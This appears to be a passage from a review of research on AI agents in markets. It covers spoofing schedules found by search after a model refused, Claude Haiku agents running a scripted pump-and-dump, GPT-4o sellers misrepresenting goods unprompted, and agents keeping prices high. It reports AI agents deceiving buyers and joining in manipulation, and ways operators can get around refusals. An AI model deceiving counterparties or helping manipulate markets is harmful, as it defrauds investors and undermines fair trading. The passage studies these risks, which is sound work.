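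A simple search program then did what the model had refused to do. It tried 40 random schedules, made 40 small changes to the best one, and kept whichever scored highest. The program only compared scores and had no representation of spoofing or surveillance. In one setting, the resulting schedule gained about 81% as much from price movements as a known spoofing script, and it triggered no alerts in 100 new simulations.

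Its success was limited. The schedules lost money overall because the attacker paid more to trade than it gained from moving the price. When the researchers replayed schedules found without controls on real stock prices, alerts appeared in 16 to 23 of 30 periods. A detector trained on examples of such schedules caught every one in simulation, though it wrongly flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large honest market maker. Even so, the comparison shows that one model's refusal doesn't stop an operator from getting the strategy elsewhere.

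### Models that accept a manipulative role

Another Anthropic model did take part in manipulation when instructed to. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) put ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 on a simulated crypto exchange and gave them roles. They told one copy, a "whale" with $500,000, to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit. The model chose the wording and timing.

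In one run, the whale created a token called MOON and privately asked the promoter to build enthusiasm for it. The promoter bought some, publicly predicted a three- to fivefold rise and privately planned to sell in the fifth round. A small investor bought, citing the promoter's claim. A safety check on the whale's wallet later blocked four attempts to sell but allowed a fifth, and the whale held no MOON by the end of that round.

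The victim, a small investor, may not have lost anything. It sold half its tokens early and by then had more cash than before it bought. The researchers therefore call the episode a pump-and-dump pattern, not a proven fraud.

The roles described the scheme and even suggested the token's name, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would manipulate a market unprompted. It does show that training against misconduct doesn't guarantee a refusal. The experiment differs from the spoofing request that Sonnet declined in several ways, including the model, the kind of manipulation and how the prompt presented it, so comparing the two results doesn't show which difference mattered.

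### Sellers that cheat and prices that stay high

Unprompted cheating by language-model agents is easier to find in simulated shops than in order books. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which sellers running on OpenAI's GPT-4o knew the quality of their goods, while buyers saw only the advertised quality and the seller's ratings. A seller earned $4 from an honest sale of a high-quality product. Selling a low-quality product as a high-quality one earned the seller $6 and cost the buyer $4.

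When the researchers questioned the sellers before they acted, every seller planned to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. But the sellers misrepresented about 46 of 357 sales, or 13%, which is less cheating than these answers suggest. The number of low-quality products was highest in the first round and then settled at a lower level, which doesn't look like a rush to cheat at the end. The questions may also have led the sellers to give these answers.

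A financial guarantee reduced the cheating. Sellers could put down a deposit, which they lost if a buyer proved the description false. For a product advertised as high quality, the deposit was $8, so a seller caught lying lost $2 instead of gaining $6. Misrepresented sales fell to 14 of about 462, and honest trade became more profitable overall.

The experiment differs from front-running because it concerns reputation, and the seller exploits what it knows about its own product rather than about someone else's order. The results are still relevant because nobody told the sellers to cheat, and changing the payoffs changed their behavior.

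Language-model agents have also kept prices high without instructions to collude. Ren and colleagues report that GPT-4 agents setting prices for competing firms quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the prompt's wording moved those prices up or down. High prices alone don't prove collusion, because agents that trade poorly can also keep prices away from the competitive level without cooperating. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a classic trading experiment with newer models and found them worse than people at reaching the competitive price. Traders running on GPT-5.4 completed between 2.2 and 3.8 trades a round on average, when six would have been ideal. Many raised or lowered their offers a cent at a time and never closed a deal.

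### Rewards, refusals and the operator's choice

Only the reward and the list of permitted actions restrain a learning agent. If spoofing earns more than honest trading, training reinforces it like any other profitable behaviour. The risk falls mainly on careful operators who never intended to break a rule. They can restrict the agent's actions or add a penalty, but only for behaviour they have thought of in advance.

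Unlike a trading agent trained only on a reward, a language model has learned about spoofing from its training text, and its developer has usually trained it to refuse some harmful requests. This can protect an honest operator from accidental misconduct, as long as the model recognises what it is doing. That is easiest when a prompt describes the whole plan, as in the spoofing request, and hardest when the model handles only one harmless-looking part, as in Byrd's experiment with social-media posts.

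Refusals do much less to restrain an operator who wants to exploit others. They can choose a model that refuses less often, split the work into tasks that each look innocent, train a learning agent, or write a bot. Sandwich attackers usually use bots already, and a bot that follows fixed rules cannot refuse.

The two kinds of agent are also becoming harder to tell apart, because some developers now train language models directly on trading profits. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tests language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning in simulated markets. The agents learned the actions that their rivals' behaviour rewarded, but only among those they readily tried. Training on profit may therefore have no spoofing to reinforce if a model's earlier training keeps it from ever trying, but it could weaken that restraint if the model occasionally spoofs and gains. The study doesn't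 test spoofing, so both possibilities remain open.

### Human searchers as the comparison

Whether AI traders are less bound by human norms depends on which humans they replace. A broker owes clients loyalty and can lose a licence for front-running them. That duty and penalty don't affect how a learning agent trades for the broker unless someone builds them into its reward. AI traders that replace brokers could therefore plausibly be less bound by these norms, although Dasgupta's experiment didn't confirm it.

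Searchers on Ethereum have much looser norms. The mining group Ethermine ran a sandwich operation in 2021, and the operator of jaredfromsubway.eth runs sandwich attacks as a business. An agent that discovered sandwiching by itself would be doing what its human competitors already do on purpose. On Solana and BNB Chain, the people who run the networks imposed the limits on sandwiching, not the searchers.

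A language model that refused to sandwich anyone would be more restrained than the people and bots that now carry out these attacks. The evidence doesn't show that models generally refuse. EVAGE's agents wrote working sandwich bots when Wen and colleagues instructed them to. The *TradeGauntlet* prompt was about spoofing, which is more clearly misconduct under US law than sandwich attacks are. A model that has learned to refuse what people commonly call market manipulation may treat a request for a sandwich bot as an ordinary programming job.
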